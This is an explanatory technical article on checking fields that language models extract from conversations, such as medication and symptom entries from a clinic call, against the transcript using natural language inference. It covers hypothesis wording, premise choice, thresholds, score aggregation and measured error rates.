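# Checking fields extracted from conversations with natural language inference: methods, measured gains and failures

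## What does an entailment check decide about a field taken from a conversation?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. An entailment check applies this task to records that a language model has extracted from a conversation. The check turns each entry into a sentence, and a second model decides whether the conversation supports it. These records include symptom lists and medication fields from medical visits, completed forms from call centres, and profiles of chat assistant users. They are much easier to search and count than transcripts, but some of their entries have no basis in what the speakers said, and a reader who sees only the record cannot tell which ones.

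### How a conversation becomes fields

The extractor is the language model that fills the record. It gets a text, a short instruction and a schema, which lists the slots, the type of value each may hold and usually a plain description of each. A slot together with its value is a field, for example "chest pain: absent". The output is normally in JSON, a machine-readable format of names and values, so software can immediately check that it matches the schema. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that an extractor can return every required field in the correct type and still get the content wrong. When human reviewers rated the fields that two models had extracted from 30 vehicle recall notices, 98.6% of the 720 ratings marked the field fully correct. But recall notices are written to be clear, whereas people in conversation interrupt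 each other, change the subject and take things back.

One source of invented values is the schema. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, includes a prompt with rules for required fields that the model cannot find. The model must use the schema's default value if there is one, choose the first option if the schema lists permitted values, and return null only if the schema allows it. Under rules like these, an allergy field with the options "none", "food" and "drug" would be filled with "none" for a patient whom nobody asked about allergies. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol of a prostate cancer study, uses a prompt for clinical documents that requires an explicit null for anything the source does not mention. The prompt also instructs the model not to infer a diagnosis from medication alone. However, a model can fail to follow such instructions.

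Other errors distort something that a speaker or writer did express. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) found that the news summarisers of the time joined a subject from one part of a sentence to an object from another, presented hypothetical events as fact and credited quotations to the wrong person. One summary described the young Prince George as about to give birth. With speech, automatic transcription and translation can add errors before a model processes the text. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of a Spanish telephone call. A relative called Ernesto had bought a car in the summary made from a human translation, but was only planning to buy one in the summary made after automatic transcription and translation.

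### An invented call

Suppose a patient with a cough calls a clinic and talks to a nurse. The patient first mentions taking metoprolol, a heart and blood pressure drug, every morning, but some minutes later corrects this and says they stopped in March. They say that their brother has chest pain but that they do not. They also say the doctor would order a scan "if the cough isn't gone by Friday". Nobody mentions allergies.

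An extractor fills five fields from this call: "metoprolol: current", "chest pain: absent", "brother's chest pain: present", "scan: ordered" and "allergies: none". Both chest pain fields are right. The metoprolol and scan fields are wrong, and nothing in the call supports the allergy field.

### Premise, hypothesis and label

Natural language inference (NLI) compares a statement, called the hypothesis, with a text that serves as evidence, called the premise. Here the premise is some or all of the conversation, and the hypothesis is a sentence made from a field. The result is one of three labels: entailment if the premise supports the hypothesis, contradiction if it conflicts with the hypothesis, and neutral if it does neither.

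The instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave to crowdworkers make the labels concrete. The workers saw a photo caption, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and wrote three new ones. A caption that is definitely true ("There are animals outdoors") gives an entailment pair. One that might be true ("Some puppies are running to catch a stick") gives a neutral pair, and one that is definitely false ("The pets are sitting on a couch") a contradiction. The five fields from the call work out like this:

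| Field | Hypothesis | What the patient said | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| metoprolol: current | The patient takes metoprolol. | Takes it every morning; later, stopped in March | Contradiction |
| chest pain: absent | The patient does not have chest pain. | Has none | Entailment |
| brother's chest pain: present | The patient's brother has chest pain. | He has it | Entailment |
| scan: ordered | The doctor has ordered a scan. | Doctor would order one if the cough persists | Neutral |
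| allergies: none | The patient has no allergies. | Nothing | Neutral |

The metoprolol label is correct only if the premise includes the correction. If the premise contained only the early remark, the correct label would be entailment and the wrong field would pass.

The label for the scan is also debatable. A doctor who would order it on Friday has presumably not ordered it yet, which points towards contradiction. Such disputes are common with the neutral label. When Bowman and colleagues had several people label the same pairs, agreement beyond chance (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. This dispute doesn't affect the check's result, because the check accepts a field on entailment and flags it on either of the other labels. Falke and colleagues point out that neutral content is unwanted in summaries too, because the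 source should entail everything in the output. The distinction does matter to the person who reviews the flagged field, since a contradiction suggests that the value needs correcting, while a neutral label suggests that nobody asked the question.

Entailment in NLI is also looser than entailment in logic. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) counted a hypothesis as entailed if a person with ordinary background knowledge would infer that it is "most likely true". That standard is reasonable for news text, but in a medical record it could allow inferring an illness from a drug that usually treats it, which *CONTEXT-PCa* forbids. An off-the-shelf entailment model inherits the standard of evidence used to label its training data.

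### Supported is not the same as true

An entailment check decides whether the conversation supports a field, not whether the field is true. The patient in the invented call may really have no allergies, which would make "Allergies: none" true. The check should still flag that field, because a clinician who sees it will assume somebody asked. The patient may also misremember when they stopped metoprolol. If they said March but it was May, the check should accept "metoprolol: stopped in March" even though it is false.

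Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, give an example of the first kind from question answering. A system asked who plays the bad guy in the television series *The Good Place* correctly answers Ted Danson. The passage it relied on states that Danson plays a character called Michael, but not that Michael is the bad guy, so their NLI model rejects the answer. This is a nuisance for someone who wants trivia answers, but it is the desired behaviour when checking a record that is supposed to document a conversation.

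From here on, a "wrong" field therefore means one that the conversation does not support, whatever the facts outside it.

### From three probabilities to accept or flag

The model that decides whether a field has support is the checker. It may be a large language model that a prompt sets to the task (an LLM judge), or an entailment model, which is a small classifier trained on NLI data. The entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis and computes one score for each label. It then raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three:

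P(entailment) = e^s(E) / (e^s(E) + e^s(N) + e^s(C))

Here s(E), s(N) and s(C) are the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Dividing by the sum makes the three probabilities add up to one. If the scores for the brother's chest pain are 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.844 for entailment, 0.114 for neutral and 0.042 for contradiction.

Whether the field passes depends on the decision rule. In one of their tests, Chen and colleagues took the most probable label, and under that rule the field passes. Sung and colleagues required the entailment probability to exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the same field is flagged, even though entailment is by far the most likely label. Raising the threshold makes the check stricter for correct and incorrect fields alike.

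Three measures describe the result. Error recall is the share of wrong fields that the checker flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct fields that it flags. The residual error rate is the share of accepted fields that are wrong. Suppose a checker flags the metoprolol and allergy fields from the call, which are both wrong, and accepts the other three, of which only the scan field is wrong. It has flagged two of the three wrong fields, so error recall is 67%. It has flagged no correct fields, so the false alarm rate is zero. One of the three accepted fields is wrong, so the residual error rate is 33%. The residual error rate depends on how many errors the extractor made as well as on the checker.

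Sung and colleagues measured the trade-off on real telephone conversations. They used statements from a dataset that Zhang and Chai (2009), in *What do We Know about Conversation Participants*, had introduced, and a standard entailment model, DeBERTa-v3. The model compared each statement with the conversation five lines at a time, and the best-matching stretch decided the outcome. Restated as error recall and false alarm rate, with statements in place of fields, their results are:

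| Threshold | Unsupported statements flagged (error recall) | Supported statements flagged (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 39.7% | 7.8% |
| 0.95 | 49.9% | 10.3% |
| 0.98 | 61.4% | 15.0% |

At a threshold of 0.9, about 60% of the unsupported statements passed the check. An entailment probability of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of such statements are supported. Many of the unsupported statements that passed had a swapped tense or mixed up the speakers, and one involved a hypothetical that the model treated as fact. The metoprolol and scan fields have similar risks.

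These numbers are a limited guide to performance on fields from an extractor, because human annotators prepared the statements and because all the annotators agreed on only half of those originally collected. Sung and colleagues used 0.9 for the rest of their work because they cared more about recognising supported statements than about catching unsupported ones. For a medication list, many people would care more about catching the unsupported ones.

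### History

The idea of checking extracted information by entailment is about twenty years old. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) set a shared task in which systems decided whether the meaning of one text follows from another. For part of the test data, annotators took relations typical of information extraction, filled the slots from a news story and wrote the result as a plain sentence. For example, systems had to decide whether "Guerrillas killed a civilian" follows from "Guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores". This is essentially the same as checking an extracted field against its source. However, the guidelines told annotators to ignore tense because the two texts might come from different dates, and in a medication list tense separates a current drug from a stopped one. The early task also allowed only yes or no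 as an answer, and the 2007 challenge added "unknown" in an optional pilot.

In *Methods for Using Textual Entailment in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Harabagiu and Hickl (2006) describe a system that dropped every candidate answer that failed an entailment test against the question and returned the best one left. Accuracy rose from 32.0% to 44.1% on questions whose expected answer type the system could identify. Entailment in conversation received less attention, although Zhang and Chai asked in 2009 whether a dialogue entails a statement about its participants, and continued the work in *Towards Conversation Entailment* (2010).

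SNLI, the caption corpus of Bowman and colleagues, had 570,152 pairs, while earlier hand-labelled sets had at most a few thousand. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) then introduced MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone and face-to-face talk. Many entailment models used as checkers were trained on MultiNLI, including the one Sung and colleagues tested. MultiNLI's premises are mostly single sentences and average 22 words, so they are far shorter than the transcript of a ten-minute call.

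An entailment model trained on other text can perform poorly on conversation. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) introduces Dialogue NLI, a dataset built from chats between crowdworkers playing invented characters. Annotators reduced each character's sentences to triples such as (i, have_pet, dog), which resemble extracted fields. Sentences that shared a triple became entailment pairs, and sentences with incompatible triples became contradictions. A model trained on SNLI labelled 47% of the test pairs correctly. The same type of model trained on Dialogue NLI reached 90%, and the best model reached 92%.

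Falke and colleagues found a similar gap in 2019 when they used NLI models to choose the most faithful of several news summaries. In a sample where 42.1% of the first-choice summaries were incorrect, the best model, a version of BERT trained on MultiNLI, reduced the share to 28.0%. Two others increased it. A fourth, ESIM, helped slightly on that sample but raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29% on fresh test data. One source sentence said that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five models gave an entailment probability of at least 96% to the claim that the house "was built for inspection", so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted the claim with every model. These models are old, and their error rates don't indicate how current ones perform. *Falsesum* (2022) attributes the poor transfer largely to the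 design of NLI datasets.

By 2021 entailment checks worked better, at least for question answering. Chen and colleagues rewrote each question and answer as a statement, and rewrote the source sentence so that it made sense on its own. A model trained on MultiNLI then rejected 78.5% of the answers to unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable ones. Used alone to measure confidence across five datasets, the same model did worse than the answering system's own scores. An entailment model matched those scores only after training on pairs made from question-answering data.

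## How is a field turned into a sentence that can be checked?

An entailment model compares two pieces of ordinary prose, so developers must first turn a field such as "metoprolol: current" into a sentence by adding the person, the verb and the tense. They can write a template for each slot, build the sentence from the slot descriptions in the schema, or train a model to merge a question with its answer. The choice matters because the entailment model judges only the resulting sentence, not the original field.

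The sentence "The patient has taken metoprolol" leaves out "current", the only wrong part of the field "metoprolol: current". In the invented call, the patient took the drug until March, so the call supports the sentence and the check misses the error.

### Fixed templates

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "The patient currently takes [drug]". Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, measured how much the wording of templates matters. Automatic systems had generated text from data about restaurants and encyclopaedia topics, the reverse of extraction, and Dušek and Kasner checked whether the text matched the data. A template turned each fact, made up of a subject, a property and a value, into a short sentence. An entailment model trained on MultiNLI then compared these sentences with the text, and a comparison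 passed if entailment was the most probable label.

They compared the text and the data in both directions. To find omissions, they used the text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. To find invented facts, they joined all the facts into one premise and used the text as the hypothesis. In their example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the text reads "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The entailment probability is 0.97 for the location but 0.04 for Blue Spice being a pub, so that fact counts as omitted. In the other direction, the entailment probability is 0.11, because the data don't mention children. The model also gave the pub fact a contradiction probability of 0.87, although the text doesn't mention this fact at all. A reviewer should therefore put little weight on whether a failed field is labelled neutral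 or contradiction.

In extraction, the conversation is the source and the record is the output, the reverse of Dušek and Kasner's setup. Their check for omissions, with the text as premise and one fact as hypothesis, finds invented fields when applied to extracted records. The opposite check would test whether the record supports everything the speakers said, which no useful record does. Dušek and Kasner recommend checking in both directions only where the output should contain all of the input. An entailment check on a record can therefore catch entries with no basis in the conversation, but not a drug that the extractor missed.

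On the restaurant data, eight handwritten templates agreed with an existing rule-based script on 93.3% of texts, while a single universal template, "The [property] of [subject] is [value]", agreed on 87.4%. The drop came from false alarms, so a clumsy sentence mostly makes extra work for reviewers. With the universal template, the share of flagged texts that had an error, according to the script, fell from 91% to 77%, while error recall rose slightly, from 89.5% to 91.3%.

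On the encyclopaedia data, specific templates raised agreement with human ratings only from 76.8% to 77.5%. Dušek and Kasner had extracted those templates automatically from example texts, and some fitted badly. For example, the nationality template, "[subject] was [value]", works for "French" but not for "United States".

The *Supplementary Material* to their paper covers 100 disagreements from each dataset. In the encyclopaedia sample, 22 involved an inaccurate template. One text correctly said a book "is written in English", but the template had produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language", and the check flagged the text. Another seven involved the format of the value, as in "René Goscinny was French people". In the restaurant sample, 40 involved the meaning of a value. Writers had expressed "family friendly: no" as "adult only", which the dataset treats as equivalent,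 but a place can be unsuitable for families without barring children. The entailment check was right and the reference wrong in 42 of the encyclopaedia cases and 45 of the restaurant ones, so the agreement figures understate the check's accuracy.

On 400 automatically generated restaurant descriptions, the check with handwritten templates agreed with expert labels 97.8% of the time. On 200 descriptions written by people, it agreed 70.0% of the time. The second result matters more for conversations, because people vary their wording far more than the automatic systems did, and probably vary it even more when they talk.

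### Sentences from the schema

Writing templates by hand takes a lot of work when a schema has hundreds of slots. But most schemas already describe each slot in plain words, and Chen, Lin and Byrne (2023) used those descriptions instead. Their paper, *Schema-Guided Semantic Accuracy*, checks the replies of dialogue systems that book haircuts, flights and similar services. Their dataset already had templates, but other researchers had designed them as input for a text generator. With those templates, the check flagged 25% of the replies that the dataset gives as correct.

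Their rules produce several candidate sentences for each slot. If a slot has one value, the rules join the slot's description and the value with "is", as in "The name of the hair stylist is Queens." If it has several values, they use "are" and a list. Yes/no slots become a question with its answer. For example, "kids_friendly=True" has the description "Whether the place is kids friendly", so it becomes "Whether the place is kids friendly? Yes." The slot's name gives a second candidate, "Is kids friendly." These sentences are awkward, but writing the rules for all 45 services took less than 20 working hours.

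To test the sentences, they took a reply known to be correct for each case and kept the candidate sentence with the highest entailment probability. They also changed the value to a wrong one, for example from True to False, and built sentences from that. A case passed if the correct reply entailed at least one of the true candidates and none of the false ones. Only 3% of cases failed. The check agreed with the majority of three human judges on 90.0% of 400 cases that passed and 76% of 25 that failed, though 25 is a very small sample.

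Tampering with correct fields exposes sentences that are too vague. If a template turns both "metoprolol: current" and "metoprolol: stopped" into "The patient has taken metoprolol", the checker will accept every correct field, so a test on correct fields alone would miss the problem. Testing a wrong value reveals it, because the checker accepts that too. In live use, no reply is known to be correct, but developers can run this test beforehand on a few dozen labelled conversations.

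The exact wording of the descriptions made little difference. Chen, Lin and Byrne repeated the test with five reworded versions of the schema, and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for separating true values from tampered ones stayed between 0.954 and 0.970.

### Merging a question with its answer

Some forms phrase their slots as questions, such as "When did the patient stop taking metoprolol?" The extracted value is then the answer, and a model can learn to combine the question and answer into a sentence. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained such a converter on about 100,000 examples, most of them from crowdworkers. The workers saw the question and answer but not the source passage, so that they could not add details from it. The same precaution makes sense for records, because a converter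 given the conversation may write what the patient said instead of what the field contains.

The trained converter handled grammar better than a rule-based one, which wrote that Madonna "was born in August 16, 1958". But the trained converter could also change the meaning. Given a question about when Johnson crashed into the wall, it wrote that Johnson "shot into the wall halfway through the race", while the rule-based converter kept the original verb.

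In a 2021 study of question answering, Chen and colleagues built a complete check around a stronger converter. For the converter, they trained T5-3B, a text-generating model with three billion parameters, on the sentences that Demszky and colleagues had collected. A second T5-3B model rewrote the evidence sentence, for example by replacing "The series" with "The series The Good Place". The rewriting matters because the hypothesis names things in full, and a premise full of pronouns may not match it.

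They also made training data for the entailment model. They ran a question-answering system on the training questions of Natural Questions, a dataset of real user questions, and converted each answer into a sentence. They labelled a pair as entailed if the answer was correct and as not entailed otherwise. They then mixed in an equal number of MultiNLI pairs, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. Demszky and colleagues had explained that labels separating neutral from contradiction would be unreliable. For example, if a text states only that a score was negative, the exact score is unknown, yet the answer "10" still contradicts the text.

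The model trained only on MultiNLI, without this extra data, flagged 78.5% of errors on unanswerable questions and raised false alarms on 17.5% of answerable ones. If a checker with those rates examined 1,000 fields, of which 100 were wrong, it would flag about 80 wrong fields and about 160 correct ones. The share of wrong fields would fall from 10% of all fields to about 3% of those accepted, but two thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

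Chen and colleagues also tested the check as a measure of confidence, having the system answer only the 20% of questions it was most confident about. Combining the entailment probability with the answering system's own probability raised F1, here measured by word overlap with the reference answers, from 81.6 to 87.1. The gain came from using both, since even the models trained on converted pairs only roughly matched the answering system when used alone. Goh and Mueller (2026) point out in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* that probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, which makes this method harder to use for extracted records.

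In a further experiment, using the question followed by the answer as the hypothesis gave worse results than converting the two into a sentence.

The authors then examined 300 of the check's errors by hand, 100 from each of three datasets. Added together, the causes were:

| Cause | Answers marked wrong but accepted | Answers marked right but rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model misjudged the pair | 26 | 109 |
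| Evidence did not support the answer | 0 | 67 |
| Support was elsewhere in the text | 0 | 31 |
| Dataset's reference answer was wrong or incomplete | 26 | 0 |
| Answer overlapped with the reference and was acceptable | 23 | 0 |
| Evidence sentence was badly rewritten | 0 | 11 |
| Question was badly converted | 5 | 2 |

The 67 answers without support are like the Ted Danson answer, and a check on a record should reject them too. Of the 80 accepted answers, 49 were fine and 31 were real errors. Bad conversion caused only seven of the 300 errors, but five of those seven are among the 31.

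### When the sentence is true but beside the point

In one conversion error, the question was "How old is the vice president of the United States?" The answering system returned "Mike Pence", who had held the office, instead of an age. The converter still produced a fluent sentence, "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States." Evidence can easily support this sentence, so the check accepts an answer that doesn't answer the question.

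The same thing can happen to a medication record. Suppose the form has the question "What dose of metoprolol did the patient take?" and the extractor fills in "every morning". A converter could well write "The patient took metoprolol every morning", which the call supports. The checker would then pass a record with a frequency in its dose slot. A fixed template would have given "The patient's dose of metoprolol was every morning", which is awkward but keeps the word "dose".

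Converters can also lose the answer entirely. Chen and colleagues describe a long question about Theodore Roosevelt's Progressive Party that asks for the party's other name. The converter copied out the background and left out the name. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati (2022), in *Using contradictions improves question answering systems*, often saw this with long or complex questions. Forcing their converter to include the answer tended to produce nonsense, so they instead added the answer to the end of any sentence that contained less than half of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). That repair would not catch the Mike Pence error, because the sentence contains the whole answer but omits the age. For a dose, an ordinary type check is simpler and more reliable. If the value has no number or unit, software can reject it before the converter builds a sentence.

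### Checking the JSON directly

An LLM judge does not strictly need a sentence, and some recent systems give it the field unchanged. *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Apple that extracts facts from Wikipedia pages and asks a second language model whether the page supports each one. This check reduced hallucinated extractions by 35%. According to the paper, the system first turns each fact into a natural-language assertion, but the sample prompt contains only a triple of a person's name, "Date of Birth" and a date. A date of birth is hard to misunderstand. A field such as "scan: ordered" is more ambiguous, because the judge has to decide whether a conditional plan to order a scan counts.

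Goh and Mueller of Cleanlab tested the company's method, CONSTRUCT, which gives the judge the document, the instructions, the schema and the complete JSON output, so the judge has the slot descriptions. In their tests on documents and data tables, asking about each field in a separate call found errors better than asking about all fields in one call. CONSTRUCT combines five differently worded calls. It did better than either approach and cost less than one call per field. It scores only top-level fields, so if a "medications" field contains four drugs with their doses, a low score does not by itself show which dose is wrong.

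Neither paper tests whether a judge does better with a sentence than with the raw field. The closest evidence is Chen and colleagues' experiment with unconverted questions, which used a small entailment model.

The need for a check also seems greatest in conversations. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on filling schemas from different sources. The best model on text passages got 83.0% of values exactly right, while the best on meeting transcripts got 23.7%. Part of the gap may come from strict scoring, which counts "USA" as wrong if the reference has "United States" and penalises lists in a different order. With partial credit for shared words, the best model on transcripts scored 46.4%. But some errors were real, such as a target market of "25 to 35" where the reference had "15 to 35 years".

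### Fields that are hard to put into words

The table below shows how a sentence can go wrong for several kinds of field, some of them new. For the dose, suppose the patient in the invented call also said they used to take half of a 50 mg tablet.

| Field | Poor hypothesis | Better hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| metoprolol: current | The patient has taken metoprolol. | The patient currently takes metoprolol. |
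| allergies: null | The patient has no allergies. | None; test the possible values instead |
| free of chest pain: false | The patient is not free of chest pain. | The patient has chest pain. |
| symptoms: cough, chest pain | The patient has a cough and chest pain. | One sentence for each symptom |
| metoprolol dose: 25 mg | The dose is 25 mg. | The patient took half of a 50 mg tablet of metoprolol. |
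| diagnosis: R05.3 | The patient has R05.3. | The patient has a chronic cough. |

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a small language model to write each hypothesis from a structured fact that includes a tense marker, "is" or "was". They added the marker to make the sentences grammatical, but in a medication list it could also distinguish a current drug from a stopped one.

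The values "none" and null are easy to confuse. If a conversation never mentions allergies, "Allergies: none" is an unsupported statement about the patient, and the check should flag it. "Allergies: null" is correct because it means only that the conversation gives no information. If the template turns both into "The patient has no allergies", the check will flag the correct field too. A null needs a different test, which builds a sentence for every value the schema permits and accepts the null only if the conversation supports none of them. This works for a short list of options but not for a free-text slot, where an LLM judge would have to look for anything the extractor missed.

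Yes/no fields have a similar problem, because an extractor may write "false" both when the patient denies a symptom and when nobody mentions it. "The patient does not have chest pain" works as a hypothesis for "chest pain: false" because the patient's denial supports it. If nobody mentioned fever, the same wording for "fever: false" would get a neutral label and be correctly flagged. Slots with negative names cause more trouble. Chen, Lin and Byrne found that a reply about a flight with a layover did not entail any of their sentences for "is_nonstop=False", including one that called the flight "not nonstop". They suggest renaming such slots or rewording their descriptions.

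Lists should normally become one sentence per item. If a single sentence covers both the cough and the chest pain, a flag doesn't show which symptom is wrong. Dušek and Kasner checked facts one at a time for the same reason. Each sentence must still include the details that link its item to the rest of the record. Without them, "The dose is 25 mg" could match any drug in the conversation, and "Chest pain is present" could match the brother's chest pain.

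Doses often need arithmetic or a change of units, which an entailment model may get wrong. Having the extractor keep the speaker's wording next to the standardised value is safer. The extractor in ODKE+ does something similar, returning the shortest wording from the page and putting any normalised value in a separate slot. For the metoprolol dose, the checker would compare "half of a 50 mg tablet" with the call, and ordinary software would calculate the 25 mg.

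A code has to be replaced with its meaning before the check. R05.3 is the code for chronic cough in the US version of the ICD-10 disease classification, but "The patient has R05.3" gives an entailment model almost nothing to compare with the call. The sentence should include the code's full meaning, even when a shorter label would read better. Suppose the patient in the call has a cough and never mentions how long it has lasted. "The patient has a chronic cough" should be flagged, but "The patient has a cough" would pass, and the wrong code would be missed.

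## Which part of the conversation should the checker read?

Besides wording the hypothesis, developers have to choose the premise, which can be a single turn (everything one speaker says before the other speaks), a question with its answer, a window of several turns or the whole transcript. A short premise often leaves out words needed to understand an answer. A long one can exceed what a small entailment model handles well, and it may contain both a statement and its later correction.

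### Why conversation makes a difficult premise

Many turns mean little without the turn before them. In an example from *Non-Sentential Utterances in Dialogue* (2015), one speaker asks "Who is your friend organizing the party?" and the other replies "Paul." The reply becomes a statement only when the reader substitutes it for the unknown in the question. In a medical call, "No" can be the only evidence for "chest pain: absent", or for "fever: absent" if the nurse asked about fever instead. Speakers shorten their questions too. *CREAD* (2021), a paper on restoring the missing parts of dialogue turns, gives the example of a user who asks whether it is going to snow and then asks only "What about this weekend?"

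Pronouns cause similar trouble even in written text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes an entailment model that compared claims with single source sentences. One sentence read "However, it was not implemented until 1998", and the claim named the programming language Plankalkül. The model labelled the pair neutral, because only the preceding sentence showed what "it" meant. Adding the surrounding text often pushed the premise past the model's limit of 512 tokens, and its results were still poor on claims that drew on several parts of the text.

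Both speakers in a conversation also say "I". If the nurse says "I take metoprolol myself" and the turn has no speaker label, it looks like good evidence for the patient's medication field. Transcripts therefore need speaker labels, or software can replace "I" with "the patient" or "the nurse" before the check.

Answers also arrive in pieces and change during a call. Form Fill completes forms from phone calls between patients and Hippocratic AI's AI agents. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients on these calls often give information off-script, spread it over several turns, or contradict and correct it later, and that some answer a question before the agent asks it.

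Form Fill handles this by processing each call twice. During the call, one component identifies which form question the speakers are discussing and extracts the answer from a narrow window around the current turn, because a model that relied on distant parts of the call could attach an answer to the wrong question. After the call, a second component searches the full transcript for candidate answers to every question and flags any conflicting answers from the patient. A final step chooses between the two components' answers or leaves the field unresolved.

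In two audits of a random 2.5% of calls in late 2025, human reviewers corrected 0.117% and 0.17% of the fields. These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how much the second reading contributed. Form Fill doesn't use an entailment check, but it does show that a working product needed both a narrow view of the conversation and a full one.

### Four possible premises

| Premise | What the checker reads | Where it tends to fail |
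|---|---|---|
| Best-matching turn | Each turn alone; the highest score counts | "No" and "I stopped that" mean little alone |
| Question–answer pair | A question and the reply to it | Patients volunteer answers or correct them later |
| Sliding window | A few consecutive turns at a time | The correction may come minutes after the statement |
| Whole transcript | Everything | Small models have length limits, and old and new statements compete |

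The question–answer pair suits scripted interviews, where most of the evidence is a "yes" or "no" directly after a question. It is less suitable for the invented call, where the patient mentioned metoprolol unprompted. A sliding window usually includes the question as well if neighbouring windows overlap. Without overlap, a boundary can fall between "Any chest pain?" and "No". Another option is to rewrite each turn so that it makes sense alone, as Chen and colleagues did with their evidence sentences.

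### Combining the scores

All of these options except the whole transcript produce several scores for each hypothesis, so the check needs a way to combine them. A common method comes from Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, who looked for errors in news summaries. They split the article and the summary into sentences and ran an entailment model on every pair. For each summary sentence they kept the highest entailment probability, and then they averaged those maxima:

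score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

Here E(i, j) is the probability that passage i entails hypothesis sentence j, and N is the number of hypothesis sentences. Their example has four article sentences and three summary sentences:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
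| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The bottom row averages 0.67, and the third column shows which sentence has no support. When the same kind of model read the whole article and the whole summary at once, it gave an entailment probability of 0.91 and missed the error.

Averaging does more harm than good for extracted records because it can hide a low-scoring field. If 19 fields score 0.98 and one scores 0.02, the record still averages 0.93. Each field should therefore get its own decision. With one sentence per field, N is 1 and the score is the maximum.

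The maximum also has a weakness, because one mistaken score is enough to pass a field. Suppose an entailment model wrongly finds support in 1% of unrelated passages. If a call has 40 passages and the mistakes are independent, an invented field has a 33% chance of passing. Laban and colleagues noted this sensitivity to extreme scores and trained a small additional layer that uses the distribution of all the scores for a sentence instead of only the highest. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, rose from 72.1% to 74.4%.

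### How long should each passage be?

For news articles, how much text the checker should read depended on the entailment model. Laban and colleagues compared single summary sentences with article passages of different lengths, using the maximum-and-average score. The table gives balanced accuracy for a model trained only on MultiNLI and for one also trained on VitaminC, a dataset of paired Wikipedia sentences that differ in a small detail.

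| Article passage | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraph | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Short passages rescued the weaker model but made almost no difference to the better one.

Checkers work better on long dialogue when they read longer passages. *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (Lattimer, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested checkers on summaries of 52 television scripts averaging 309 turns and about 6,000 tokens. It reports AUC, the probability that a checker ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. SummaC's trained version scored 0.509, and another method that splits the source into sentences scored 0.422. The paper's own method, SCALE, scored 0.761. SCALE cuts the script into large passages, asks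 the language model Flan-T5 whether each one implies the summary sentence, and keeps the highest probability.

SCALE uses a different model from its rivals, so passage length can't explain the whole gap. But Lattimer and colleagues also varied the length while keeping the model fixed, and performance rose sharply up to about 1,000 tokens. One likely reason is that the evidence is scattered, as annotators marked an average of five relevant turns for each supported summary sentence. A medication field usually needs fewer turns than a plot summary, so these results may overstate how much context a field needs.

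### A benchmark on a laptop

Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, measured what a small entailment model can do on an ordinary laptop processor. They used DeBERTa-v3-base, a model with 184 million parameters, trained on MultiNLI and two other datasets. The test items came from HaluEval, a collection of correct texts and plausible false ones written by ChatGPT. For each of three tasks they set the decision threshold on 1,000 items and tested on another 2,000. The table shows AUC for the entailment model alone and for its combination with a measure of text similarity:

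| Task | Entailment model alone | With text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.795 | 0.873 |
| Dialogue | 0.713 | 0.749 |
| Summaries | 0.567 | 0.574 |

The dialogue task checks replies, not extracted fields, against background knowledge supplied with the conversation, for example whether a reply names the right director of a film. The premise was up to 800 characters of that knowledge plus up to the last 200 characters of the conversation, so the task barely tests how well the model uses a conversation as evidence. Even on this task, the entailment model alone flagged 78.1% of the false replies at the chosen threshold, and its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about half of the correct ones.

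The gain from text similarity may not carry over to records either. The combined score treats high similarity to the source as a sign of error, because ChatGPT wrote the false items to sound on-topic. A correct field that repeats the patient's own words would therefore be scored as more likely to be wrong.

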